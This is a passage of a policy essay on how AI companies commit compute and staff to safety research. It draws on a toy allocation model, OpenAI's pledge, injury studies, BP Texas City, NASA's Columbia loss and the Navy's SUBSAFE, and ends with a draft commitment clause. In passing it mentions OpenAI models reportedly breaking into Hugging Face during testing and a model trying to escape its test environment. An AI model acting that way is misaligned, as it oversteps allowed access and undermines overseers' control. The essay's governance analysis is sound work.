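The manager in the third row still follows the declaration and counts safety double, but safety gets a smaller share than it did before the declaration. To hold safety's share at 18 percent, the manager would have had to raise *w* from 2 to 6, in proportion to the competition.

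A floor of 18 percent would have held the share by itself, as long as nobody could lower it. But the pressure to lower it would be strong, because at that floor, with *a* at 27, the last chip in safety work would be worth three times as much to the manager if it were moved to capability work. If the person who divides the chips also sets the floor, it will therefore last only as long as that person accepts what looks like a bad trade every quarter.

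In this model, buying more chips changes the amounts but not the shares. Say the company had 100 chips when safety's share was 18 percent, and has 1,700 now that it is 7 percent. Safety work has gone from 18 chips to about 120. The company could truthfully announce a more than sixfold increase in chips for safety, even though safety's share had fallen by more than half.

The model is highly simplified. It has one manager and no politics, and its formula never lets a share reach zero, whereas a real company can close a team. Nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *w* at an AI company.

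A declared priority may not change *w* at all, because some priorities only break ties. Suppose there are chips left for one more experiment, and the manager scores a capability proposal at 71 and a safety proposal at 70. Under a rule that safety wins ties, the chips still go to capability. Ties are rare when scores are this fine, so the rule almost never changes who gets the chips, however prominently the company announces it. If the manager scored proposals in steps of ten, both would get 70 and safety would win. A promise to choose safety "other things being equal" therefore depends heavily on how often other things are equal, and they rarely will be in a company with large sums at stake in each product.

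### The case that declarations have force of their own

The same research also gives good reason to think that declaring a priority can matter. If attention determines what a company does, a declaration that directs attention has some effect. Ocasio describes field experiments by Robert Cialdini and his colleagues on littering in parks and parking garages. Written signs changed how much people littered, and signs with messages more closely related to littering had a larger effect. People also littered less when they saw a single piece of litter than when they saw none, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. A specific safety declaration could work like the signs, and a public breach of it might even strengthen the rule for a while.

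A declaration also gives staff something to appeal to. Before July 2023, an alignment researcher at OpenAI who asked for more chips was competing with many other applicants. After that, the researcher could also point out that the company had publicly promised the chips. Executives could still refuse, and reportedly did.

People who care about safety are more likely to join a company that says it cares too, and they still care when the budget gets tight. Meyer and Rowan themselves thought that displays of commitment had some substance, because the people who take part in them also commit to "making things work out backstage". Such people can have real bargaining power. *Content and process* notes that people gain power by controlling resources that others value, and skilled AI researchers are very hard to replace. If a company recruits them by promising to prioritize safety and then breaks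 that promise, they can punish it.

A public promise then becomes harder to back out of. After its pledge, OpenAI faced public embarrassment and questions from senators that it could have avoided by promising nothing. Defenders of declarations hope that a company that makes a promise partly for show will find, over the years, that keeping it is easier than explaining why it hasn't. "Moral entrapment" and "creeping commitment", from the title of *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (2012), describe this hope well.

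The allocation model also supports this side. Safety's share fell from 10 percent to 7 percent, but without the declaration, the same company under the same competition would have given safety only about 4 percent. Safety therefore got nearly twice what it would have got otherwise, and a sceptic who says the declaration failed because the share fell from 10 percent is making the wrong comparison.

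In the OpenAI example, the embarrassment came too late to help Superalignment's experiments. The team had already been short of chips for months, and most of the embarrassment came after the team no longer existed. Such late embarrassment can discourage another company from breaking a similar promise, or from making one.

### What each side predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about records that a company has and outsiders sometimes see.

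| Event | If declarations mostly leave resources alone | If declarations have force of their own |
|---|---|---|
| The first few budget rounds after a declaration | New teams, titles and documents appear, but safety's share of chips and staff barely moves | The share rises, without an incident to prompt it |
| A rival releases a much stronger model | Safety's share falls as far as at companies that declared nothing | It falls less than at those companies |
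| Staff cite the declaration when asking for resources | They win no more often than before | They win some requests that they would have lost |
| A serious incident | Resources arrive afterwards and then drift away | More resources were there beforehand, and any increase lasts |
| The team's strongest champion leaves | Its resources leave too | Others make the same claim and succeed |
| Staff and outsiders press for details | The wording stays vague or loosens | The wording becomes more exact |

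OpenAI's handling of its pledge mostly fits the middle column, from the refused requests for chips to the looser wording of 2024. But this is only one company, and its board briefly removed the chief executive during that period.

Comparing companies can mislead, because those that make strong declarations may be the ones whose leaders cared most about safety to begin with, and these leaders might have given it a large share of resources without a declaration. Better evidence comes from cases where a company with the same leaders makes or drops a declaration while its rivals do neither. Such cases are rare among AI companies, which is one reason to look at industries that have kept accident and injury records through decades of safety slogans.

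## How safety-first policies fared in other industries

Oil companies, airlines, manufacturers and space agencies have said for decades that safety comes first. Since nearly all say it, the slogan can't explain why some have more accidents than others. Researchers have instead studied what happens when money runs short or a financial target is close. After some disasters, investigators have also read budgets and interviewed staff.

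### Injuries when money is short

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested whether workers suffer more injuries when their employer has less money to spend. They matched workplace injury records from the United States Bureau of Labor Statistics to the parent companies' accounts. Their sample had 43,721 yearly records from 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 companies. The average workplace had about four injuries a year for every 100 workers.

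They looked first at debt, because a company deep in debt must pay interest and finds it harder to borrow more. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, allowing for trends in its industry and state. A rise of about 22 percentage points in the company's ratio of debt to assets (one standard deviation) was associated with 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. At an average workplace, that would raise the rate from 4.13 to about 4.36 injuries per 100 workers. The effect is modest, but larger than existing estimates of the reduction in injuries from a safety inspection that ends in a fine. Injuries were linked to earlier debt but not to later debt, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the borrowing.

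Bad management could still cause both debt and injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, a tax law let companies bring home foreign profits at a rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
- In 2007 and 2008, the credit crisis hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at the wrong moment.
- Throughout the period, swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

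The results from the three unrelated events broadly agreed. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would cut injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies, and Cohn and Wardlaw don't claim to have ruled out every other explanation. But a hidden cause would have had to produce the same pattern in all three events.

Cohn and Wardlaw think safety is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. Companies generally don't track what they spend on it. An earlier study found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations, which seems to contradict Cohn and Wardlaw's result. The two suggest that companies short of money may save in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule, so an inspector could find no violations even as safety became a lower priority.

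Lenders can add to the pressure to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety*, a 2023 paper, studied companies that had broken the terms of their loans, which gives creditors more control over them. The cost-cutting that followed made workplaces less safe.

AI companies are usually short of chips rather than cash, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how much safety work they would cut. But alignment research is at least as easy to cut as workplace safety, because its benefits are slow and hard to measure. Nobody could repeat the study on AI companies today, because they have no shared measure comparable to injury counts.

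### Injuries near a target

A company that is making plenty of money can also neglect safety if it is about to miss a target. Investors often punish companies that fall even slightly short of analysts' profit forecasts. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or just beat the forecast, which are more likely to have strained to reach it, with those that missed it or beat it comfortably. The sample had 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011.

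OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one in 24 workers suffered an injury or illness at companies that narrowly met financial forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, a difference of about 12 percent. The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. This is a correlation, and no one directly observed managers cutting training to meet a forecast.

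Caskey and Ozel also report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that the link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In each of these settings, someone could penalise managers for neglecting safety. Outside attention can also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, even though analysts also write the forecasts that create the pressure.

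Airline accidents show a similar pattern. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied the records of all large US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007 (Dawn, 2015). He found that accident risk was highest when airlines were very close to their financial targets and fell as they moved further above or below them (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*).

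For an AI company, the target might be a launch date or a rival's test score. If the pattern carries over, a team would be most tempted to shorten safety testing when doing so would let it just make its launch date, since a team far behind schedule gains less from saving three days.

Gaba and Greve's research seems to point the other way. They found that airlines respond more strongly to safety problems when profits are low, apparently out of fear for their survival. They looked at what airlines did after an accident that destroyed an aircraft. Replacing a model with a poor record is expensive, because the airline sells at a discount and buys at a premium. Even so, airlines with above-average safety records increased their aircraft sales after such an accident by 55 percent when profits were low and by 29 percent when they were high, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts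 Between Profits and Safety*. Among airlines with below-average records, the less profitable were 50 percent more likely to sell.

Gaba and Greve accept that low profits tend to worsen an airline's safety record, and they suggest that executives may replace aircraft partly to make up for cost-cutting elsewhere. So an airline can neglect safety in many small decisions and still take it very seriously in a large one, such as whether to replace aircraft.

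That large decision followed a crash that everyone could see and trace to one airline. An AI company may get no such warning if its models cause harm that is spread thinly or hard to trace. Its executives would then have little reason to fear that the harm could put the company out of business, even if its finances were tight.

### What workers think the priority is

Dov Zohar, an Israeli organisational psychologist, measured effective priority by asking workers about it. He called it safety climate, their shared view of how important safety really is where they work. They form this view mostly from what managers do when safety and output conflict. Suppose a guard comes loose on a machine while an order is running late. Whether the supervisor stops the machine or tells the crew to be careful and keep going will teach them more about the importance of safety than a poster could.

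Zohar first measured safety climate in 1980, with a questionnaire for workers in 20 Israeli factories. In a study published in 2000, he compared 53 work groups in a single repair centre. The groups all had the same official policy, but they differed in how seriously they thought their supervisors took safety. Those that rated their supervisors higher had fewer minor injuries over the next five months.

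In 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined many such studies and found a correlation of about −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its later injuries, where 0 would mean no link and −1 a perfect one. The link is real but weak, accounting for only about 6 percent of the variation in injuries. Injuries were slightly more strongly correlated with later climate, at about −0.29, so the surveys partly reflect workers' memory of recent accidents. Workers' view of management's commitment predicted injuries more reliably than anything else the surveys asked about.

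In a 2002 experiment, Zohar gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked with their workers about safety, and showed their managers the same figures. The supervisors began to raise safety more often, and minor injuries fell. Supervisors who got no feedback didn't change.

An AI company could run such a survey cheaply, without waiting for an accident. It could ask staff what happened the last time a safety test threatened a launch date, and whether the company changed the test or the date. Leike's complaint that safety had taken a back seat at OpenAI was one person's answer to a similar question. But factory workers can see a loose machine guard and are the ones who get hurt, while an AI company's staff can honestly report that safety comes first without knowing whether the model they are testing is dangerous.

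### BP's Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through an old vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. Two reports on BP's failures came out in 2007, one from the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, and one from a panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state.

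The Chemical Safety Board traced the disaster partly to years of cost-cutting. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent, and it asked for another 25 percent cut for 2005, although much of the plant was old and in poor repair. In 2002 it passed up a chance to replace the vent stack with a flare, which burns escaping vapour safely. The board also blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve. Cohn and Wardlaw cite that decision as an example of how cost pressure affects safety.

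During these years BP measured safety mainly by its personal injury rate, which covers mishaps such as falls, cuts and burns. The rate also counted towards bonuses. At Texas City it looked good in 2004, even though workers had died there that year. Process safety, by contrast, means keeping dangerous substances inside the pipes and tanks. Handrails and goggles prevent many injuries but not process failures such as an overfilled tower. The Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

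A consulting firm surveyed the workers in the months before the explosion, and many said that the refinery rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else. Their answers were a better warning than the injury rate. Management had the results by early 2005, too late to do much with them.

Texas City also shows a weakness in the injury studies. Researchers study ordinary injuries because there are enough of them to count, but a company can reduce those while a catastrophe becomes more likely. A link between tight budgets and sprained backs is therefore only indirect evidence about explosions. Similarly, an AI company's count of the harmful requests its filters block may be accurate and improving, but it is weak evidence about whether a future model would try to escape its test environment.

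BP could have measured process safety if it had chosen to, because engineers already understood how towers overfill and why a flare is safer than an open stack. AI companies can't yet do the same for many of the harms that worry AI researchers, because nobody knows what to measure.

### NASA before the loss of Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam insulation had come off the fuel tank at launch and made a hole in the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

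After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA set up an office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

Over the decade before the accident, the shuttle programme's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, while NASA's as a whole lost 13 percent. The programme's workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. Much of the budget pressure came from the International Space Station, which kept running over budget. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that NASA had to cover the station's overruns from its money for human spaceflight. This protected NASA's other work at the expense of the shuttle, the only other large programme in that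 part of the budget. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

Money set aside for safety was also diverted to other costs. After the White House backed a safety upgrade programme for the space shuttle, NASA planned to spend $1.836 billion on shuttle upgrades over five years. A year later, NASA had cut the plan to $1.220 billion, mainly because the shuttle's running costs had risen and its total budget was fixed.

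The board found no simple answer to whether the cuts had made the shuttle unsafe. An outside review in 1994 had judged that the early cuts came mostly from greater efficiency. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA for most of this period, complained that year that people claimed every cut would affect shuttle safety, and he didn't believe them. His doubt was reasonable, since anyone defending a budget has a reason to call it safety spending. But the board thought that by 2003 the programme was "operating too close to too many margins".

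The schedule made things worse. From 2001 the White House and Congress treated NASA as on probation over the space station's costs, and NASA set February 19, 2004, as the launch date for a key part of the station. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. In monthly briefings for NASA's head, more than half the slides typically covered how many spare days remained. Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the board sided with the workforce.

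In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank came off during another shuttle's launch. Managers had always classed such a loss as an "in-flight anomaly", but they gave this one a less serious label. The deadline for finding the cause slipped until after Columbia's flight. When foam struck Columbia, engineers wanted pictures of the wing. Managers had decided before any analysis that the damage was a maintenance problem, and they didn't ask for any.

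The safety staff were in a weak position to object. Shuttle managers bought safety services from the space centres, so the people checking the programme depended on it for their funding. The programme manager had only one safety staff member. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the programme, the centre and headquarters on safety, and he ran a pre-launch review that partly assessed his own work. In meetings, safety staff almost always had less information and fewer analysts than the other side. The board wrote that, under those conditions, cost and schedule could "easily and unintentionally" sway safety decisions.

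An AI safety team that gets its chips from the head of research is in a similar position. But investigators study organisations after disasters, and almost any organisation looks hurried and underfunded when examined closely. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its two accidents, many under the same pressures. So although the Columbia report is good evidence of how safety lost its influence at NASA, it is much weaker evidence of how often such a loss leads to disaster.

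### The independent technical authority

The board recommended that an independent technical authority, rather than the people running the shuttle programme, own the safety requirements and decide on every waiver. The authority would have its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member whom Warwick quoted at the time. In the report's summary, which Spaceflight Now published, the board also called for an independent safety organisation with authority at every level.

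NASA set up a technical authority before it resumed flights in 2005. Michael Griffin, who took over the agency that year, soon reorganised it to run through the space centres but kept it outside the programmes' chain of command. Its hardest public test came in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because some of the foam could still break off. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, had resigned as head of the shuttle programme ten years earlier in a dispute over its management. Griffin overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery flew safely.

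Before Columbia, worried engineers had struggled to reach the people in charge. In 2006 the objection came from two of NASA's most senior officials, and Griffin had to overrule them openly. The reform was still limited, because Griffin made the final decision and was also responsible for the schedule. One safe flight doesn't show that he was right. The shuttles flew until 2011 without losing another crew, although better tanks and inspections in orbit probably explain much of that record.

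### A priority that held

The board's best example of a safety priority that lasted was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. The Navy started it in 1963, two months after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board. The Navy restricted how deep a submarine could go and how it could manoeuvre until it passed an independent check. A captain who wanted full use of his submarine therefore needed the safety work done. Before Challenger's last flight, by contrast, NASA had in effect asked a contractor to prove that it wasn't safe to launch.

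The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two programmes in some detail:

| | Space shuttle before 2003 | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Clearly written, but easier to waive | Clearly written, with few waivers |
| Power to relax them | Largely with the shuttle programme | Needs approval from both the technical authority and a separate checking organisation |
| Checks on compliance | Staff who depended on the programme for money | A central organisation independent of the programme |
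| Budget pressure | One manager had to balance cost, schedule and safety | Relatively little effect on safety decisions |
| Past accidents | No formal training based on them | Extensive training based on lost submarines |

SUBSAFE's record is strong. The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It has lost only one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not completed its SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13 in the 40 years to 2003. Early submarines were much more dangerous than nuclear ones, so SUBSAFE doesn't account for the whole improvement. Still, this record is far better evidence than a few years without an accident at a company that had never had one.

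The board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and has no stake in their cost or schedule. Rockets it checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. That comparison is less convincing, because the Air Force may have been using more proven rockets.

AI companies could copy much of SUBSAFE's structure by giving someone outside the product and research teams control of the safety requirements and restricting each new model until it passes. This was easier for the Navy, partly because it doesn't lose customers to a rival when it keeps a submarine in port. SUBSAFE also only has to keep water out of the submarine and bring it back to the surface if water gets in. Engineers know what causes flooding and can test a pipe under pressure, but they have no comparable list of what makes an AI model safe.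 Strictly enforcing the wrong list would repeat BP's mistake.

Some AI safety work is closer to flood protection, because a company can set a specific requirement and check whether it has been met. Before testing a model for dangerous abilities, the company can specify which outside systems the model must not be able to reach, and have people from outside the team try to get past the barriers. Such a rule would have applied directly to the test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Setting a similar requirement for alignment research is much harder, because nobody can yet specify what test a model would have to pass.

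## Wording the commitment and counting safety work

An AI company can promise chips and staff to alignment research even if it can't yet specify a test for that research. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge showed that the value of such a promise depends heavily on its wording. The drafter has to choose a form, state the base for any percentage, and decide which work counts as safety, a decision that can matter more than the percentage itself.

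### Five forms of promise

The weakest form of commitment is a rank, such as "safety comes first", which doesn't commit the company to any particular amount. A company can instead promise a share of the total, or a fixed amount, such as a number of chips or chip-hours. It can also promise a floor, which is a minimum share or amount. With a gate, the company agrees not to train or release a model until it has met some condition, but promises no resources.

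Suppose a company with 100 chips makes one of these promises to its safety researchers:

| Promise | The total grows to 300 chips | The total shrinks to 50 chips | A rival ships a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank: "safety comes first" | No definite amount | No definite amount | No definite amount |
| Share: 10% | 30 chips | 5 chips | Same share, but managers want the chips back more |
| Fixed amount: 10 chips | 10 chips, now 3% | 10 chips, now 20% | Same 10 chips, same temptation |
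| Floor: 10% or 10 chips, whichever is larger | At least 30 chips | At least 10 chips | Same minimum, same temptation |
| Gate: no release before a test | No chips, but the release waits | No chips, but the release waits | The release still waits, and managers want an easier test |

For research, the best of these is the floor that combines a share with an amount, because it works in both good and bad years. A gate suits work with a clear end, such as testing a model before its release.

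A company may worry about committing a share of its compute to safety research before it knows how useful that research will be. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules tested, committing early had little downside unless the safety work also advanced capability. In the baseline case, giving safety research its compute early, and taking that compute from customers, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a milder assumption. These percentages depend on assumed inputs and aren't forecasts, but they give anyone drafting a commitment a reason to refuse a schedule that leaves most of the compute until the end.

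A commitment can also raise safety's share of compute when models reach a certain capability level. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes giving safety 25 percent of compute by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models on a single scale and on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent figure is based on nuclear plants, where safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of capital costs at the low end. The analogy is weak because nuclear engineers already know how to build the protections that money pays for. The trigger is more useful than the number because executives may accept a commitment more readily when it won't take effect for some time.

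IFP, a think tank, suggests a similar condition based on how much risky AI research AI has automated. Past a threshold, companies would have an incentive to move resources either to making that research safer or to spreading the use of AI. To direct the resources to safety, a drafter would need to rule out the second option, because otherwise a company could comply by serving more customers.

### The base, the period and the people

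The base is the total from which a promised share is calculated. If a company splits its compute evenly between research and serving customers, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2025, 10 percent of research compute is only 5 percent of all compute.

Even careful readers lose track of which total a percentage is based on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on the company's own compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), 6 percent of the compute used for AI research and development went to safety work between July 13 and 20. Within the part of that research that AI agents directed, the share was 12 percent. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, is consistent with these figures.

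However, Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring", which changes both the total being divided and the kind of work counted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) treated the 12 percent as the share of all research compute used by AI-driven research. Infobae and Soni are probably right, because their accounts agree in detail. If research takes about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, as its spending suggests, 6 percent of research compute is about 4 percent of the company's total compute.

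A promised increase also needs a starting point. Head Topics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*, a summary of a Breitbart article, reports that Mark Chen of OpenAI said in September that the company had shifted 5 to 10 percent of its computing resources from training new models to safety work. The summary doesn't give the previous level or define safety work.

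The measurement period should be short enough to expose a shortfall but long enough that one week with or without a large training run doesn't distort the result. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest publishing the division of compute every two weeks. A quarter fits better with how OpenAI sets its budgets, provided the company must make up any shortfall soon afterwards.

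A company can commit compute to a safety team or purpose. Either commitment can fail, because the company can close the team or stretch the purpose to cover work it was already doing. The safer option is to name a narrow purpose and give one senior person the right to spend the compute on it. A different person, preferably the executive who allocates compute, should answer to the board if the compute doesn't arrive.

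The last detail is who can reduce or withdraw the commitment, and on what grounds. Anthropic's planned public benefit fund shows how much this matters, though it is unrelated to safety budgets. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the fund will start with 5 percent of the company's shares and get another 2 percent, at the board's discretion, for every 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. When Anthropic announced the fund in October 2026, it had not disclosed the baseline but promised details within months, and until then only the initial 5 percent is a definite promise.

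### What should count

A strict definition of safety work leaves out some useful work, while a loose one lets a company meet its commitment by relabelling other work as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of capability work that experts would mostly apply in the same way, and that still works when companies reframe their projects to get round it. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work. Their aim is to limit capability work, but the same preference suits a minimum commitment to safety, where it means not counting doubtful work as safety work.

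Training a model to follow instructions should not count as safety work, even though a model that ignores its instructions can be dangerous and the techniques owe a lot to alignment research. Customers pay for models that do what they ask, so the company would do this training without any safety promise. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that applied alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. By contrast, an experiment on whether a model still behaves well when nobody can check its work should count.

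Product moderation should have its own line in the accounts. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons is safety work, but if filters counted toward a minimum for safety research, a company with enough customers could meet it with filters alone. Dean and Larsen's example accounts list the two separately, with 4 percent of compute for safeguard filters and 4 percent for research that does little to improve capabilities.

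Security should have a separate line too, measured mostly in staff and money. It protects the company's trade secrets as well as the public.

Live monitoring is expensive enough to dwarf other safety spending. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to all of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 chip-hours, or about 17 percent. Monitoring is valuable and a company should promise to do it, but the promise should specify how much activity the monitors cover. Research into better monitoring methods can count towards the research floor. If the company trains its next model on what the monitors collect, that training is capability work.

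Research that helps both safety and capability is the hardest to classify. Dean and Larsen count anything with a positive effect on capability as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Anthropic was less strict, but according to Soni it still counted compute as capability work if that compute advanced both equally, and it called its 6 percent figure conservative for that reason.

Dean and Larsen's rule makes sense for a cap on capability work, but it is too strict as a test for a safety floor. Almost any good explanation of how a model works could help someone improve it, and researchers might avoid useful projects to stay eligible. A project should count toward the floor if its main purpose is safety, and as capability work if the two purposes are equal. Researchers should write down why a project counts as safety work before they begin. Splitting each project into percentages would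 invite constant bargaining.

### One budget, several percentages

The invented budget below is for a company that uses 1,000 units of compute in a quarter, half for research and half for serving customers. The narrow definition of safety work follows the decisions above, and the broad one includes everything a press office might reasonably call safety.

| Work | Units | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
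| Answering customers | 420 | | |
| Product moderation | 40 | | 40 |
| Live monitoring of customers' use | 40 | | 40 |
| Capability experiments and training | 370 | | |
| Training models to follow instructions | 60 | | 60 |
| Security research | 10 | | 10 |
| Research that helps both equally | 30 | | 30 |
| Alignment research and dangerous-capability tests | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 210 |

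Under the narrow definition, safety gets 3 percent of all compute, or 6 percent of research compute. Under the broad definition, the company could say that it spends 21 percent of all its compute on safety, even though only 30 units in 1,000 go to the work that most needs protecting. It could also, by mistake or on purpose, report 42 percent by dividing the 210 units in the broad count by the 500 units of research compute, even though 80 of the 210 were never research.

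Suppose the company has promised safety 10 percent of its research compute, or 50 units, and is 20 units short. It can move 20 units from capability work, or it can reclassify the mixed research as safety work and report 12 percent without moving any compute. The researchers on those projects may sincerely think of them as safety work. Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because it can happen without deliberate deception.

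Their remedy is for the company to log every job on its chips, including who ran it and what code and data it used, and then publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. The chance that 30 independent draws would all miss the mislabelled work is about 0.1 percent if a fifth of the supposed safety compute is mislabelled, and 21 percent if a twentieth is. The sample is therefore much better at catching large-scale relabelling than small amounts of it, and it works only if readers can recognise capability research from a short description.

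### Counting from outside

Outsiders usually have no access to such logs, so they count publications or people. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety" and "testing", then used a language model to remove false matches. Of the companies' 2,157 papers, 383 (18 percent) were about safety and reliability. After adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked at each institution, they put the share at 16 percent for the companies and 12 percent for the universities.

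Their definition covers performance testing and work that makes models "functional, helpful, and harmless", so it includes a good deal of ordinary product improvement. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, measures safety and ethics research separately. Combining the two would give a larger share from the same papers.

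*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tracks the share of individual companies' publications that concern safety over time. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which a language model classified as safety or not from their titles alone. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. The author had expected Anthropic to do best, and suggests that its product teams may simply be publishing more.

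The results are fragile. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year. A short blog post counts as much as a major paper. Anthropic publishes many safety articles only on a separate alignment blog, so a count of its main blog would miss them.

A more basic problem is that publication counts can overstate safety's share of a company's research. Companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models better, because rivals could use it, but they have less reason to hide safety research. Imagine a company with 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects that publishes 8 safety papers and 9 capability papers. Safety would make up 47 percent of its papers but only 10 percent of its projects. If the company then published even less of its capability research, safety's share of its papers would rise further. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between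 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's own figure for safety's share of its compute, 6 percent, is well below safety's 16 percent share of company papers. The gap is in the direction expected if companies publish safety work more readily than other work. It can't be used to measure that bias, because the first figure covers a week of compute at one company and the second covers five years of papers at five companies. Published shares are best read as a record of what companies choose to show.

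Staff counts avoid that bias but still depend on how safety work is defined. Olson's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), made a rough estimate of safety staff and compared spending on safety roles to a rounding error. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary, gives her count as about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. It puts about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, and criticizes the count for not defining safety work. A count of full-time safety staff also leaves out engineers who spend part of their week on safety.

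### Spending or results

All these figures measure inputs, and a critic can fairly object that the public needs safe models, whatever resources go into them. A compute floor rewards a manager for using chips, even on experiments nobody needed. According to Infobae, Anthropic has pointed out that safety research usually takes less compute than training the largest models. A low share of compute therefore doesn't prove neglect.

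The objection holds where a company can observe results. For security and monitoring, a promise to keep test models off outside networks, or to screen every action by an AI agent, is better than a promise to spend. But no test yet shows whether alignment research on future models has worked, so if the company promised only results, its executives would choose the measure and could pick one they already met. A spending floor is crude, but it at least gives the researchers a chance to find something out. To limit waste, the head of safety should be able to hand back compute that the researchers can't use.

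### A model clause

The numbers in this clause are placeholders, and it covers compute only.

> 1. In each calendar quarter, the Company will give Safety Research at least 10 percent of its Research Compute or 50 million H100-equivalent hours, whichever is larger.

Fifty million hours is about 23,000 H100s running all quarter. Counting in H100-equivalents stops the company from meeting the floor with a large number of old, slow chips.

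> 2. Research Compute means all chip-hours available to the Company, on chips it owns, rents or borrows, except those it uses to serve customers or to filter and monitor that service.

If the commitment left out the words "rents or borrows", the company could raise safety's share of compute by running capability experiments on a partner's chips, which wouldn't count toward the total. The total includes idle chips, so switching some off doesn't reduce the minimum safety must receive.

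> 3. Safety Research means research whose main purpose is to discover or reduce serious harm from AI systems. It excludes training models to follow instructions, product moderation, security and live monitoring, which the Company will report separately. It also excludes any project that the Company expects to advance capability as much as safety.

People will argue about what counts as "main purpose", and the researchers' written reasons should help settle those arguments. Reporting the excluded work on separate lines gives it credit without counting it toward the floor.

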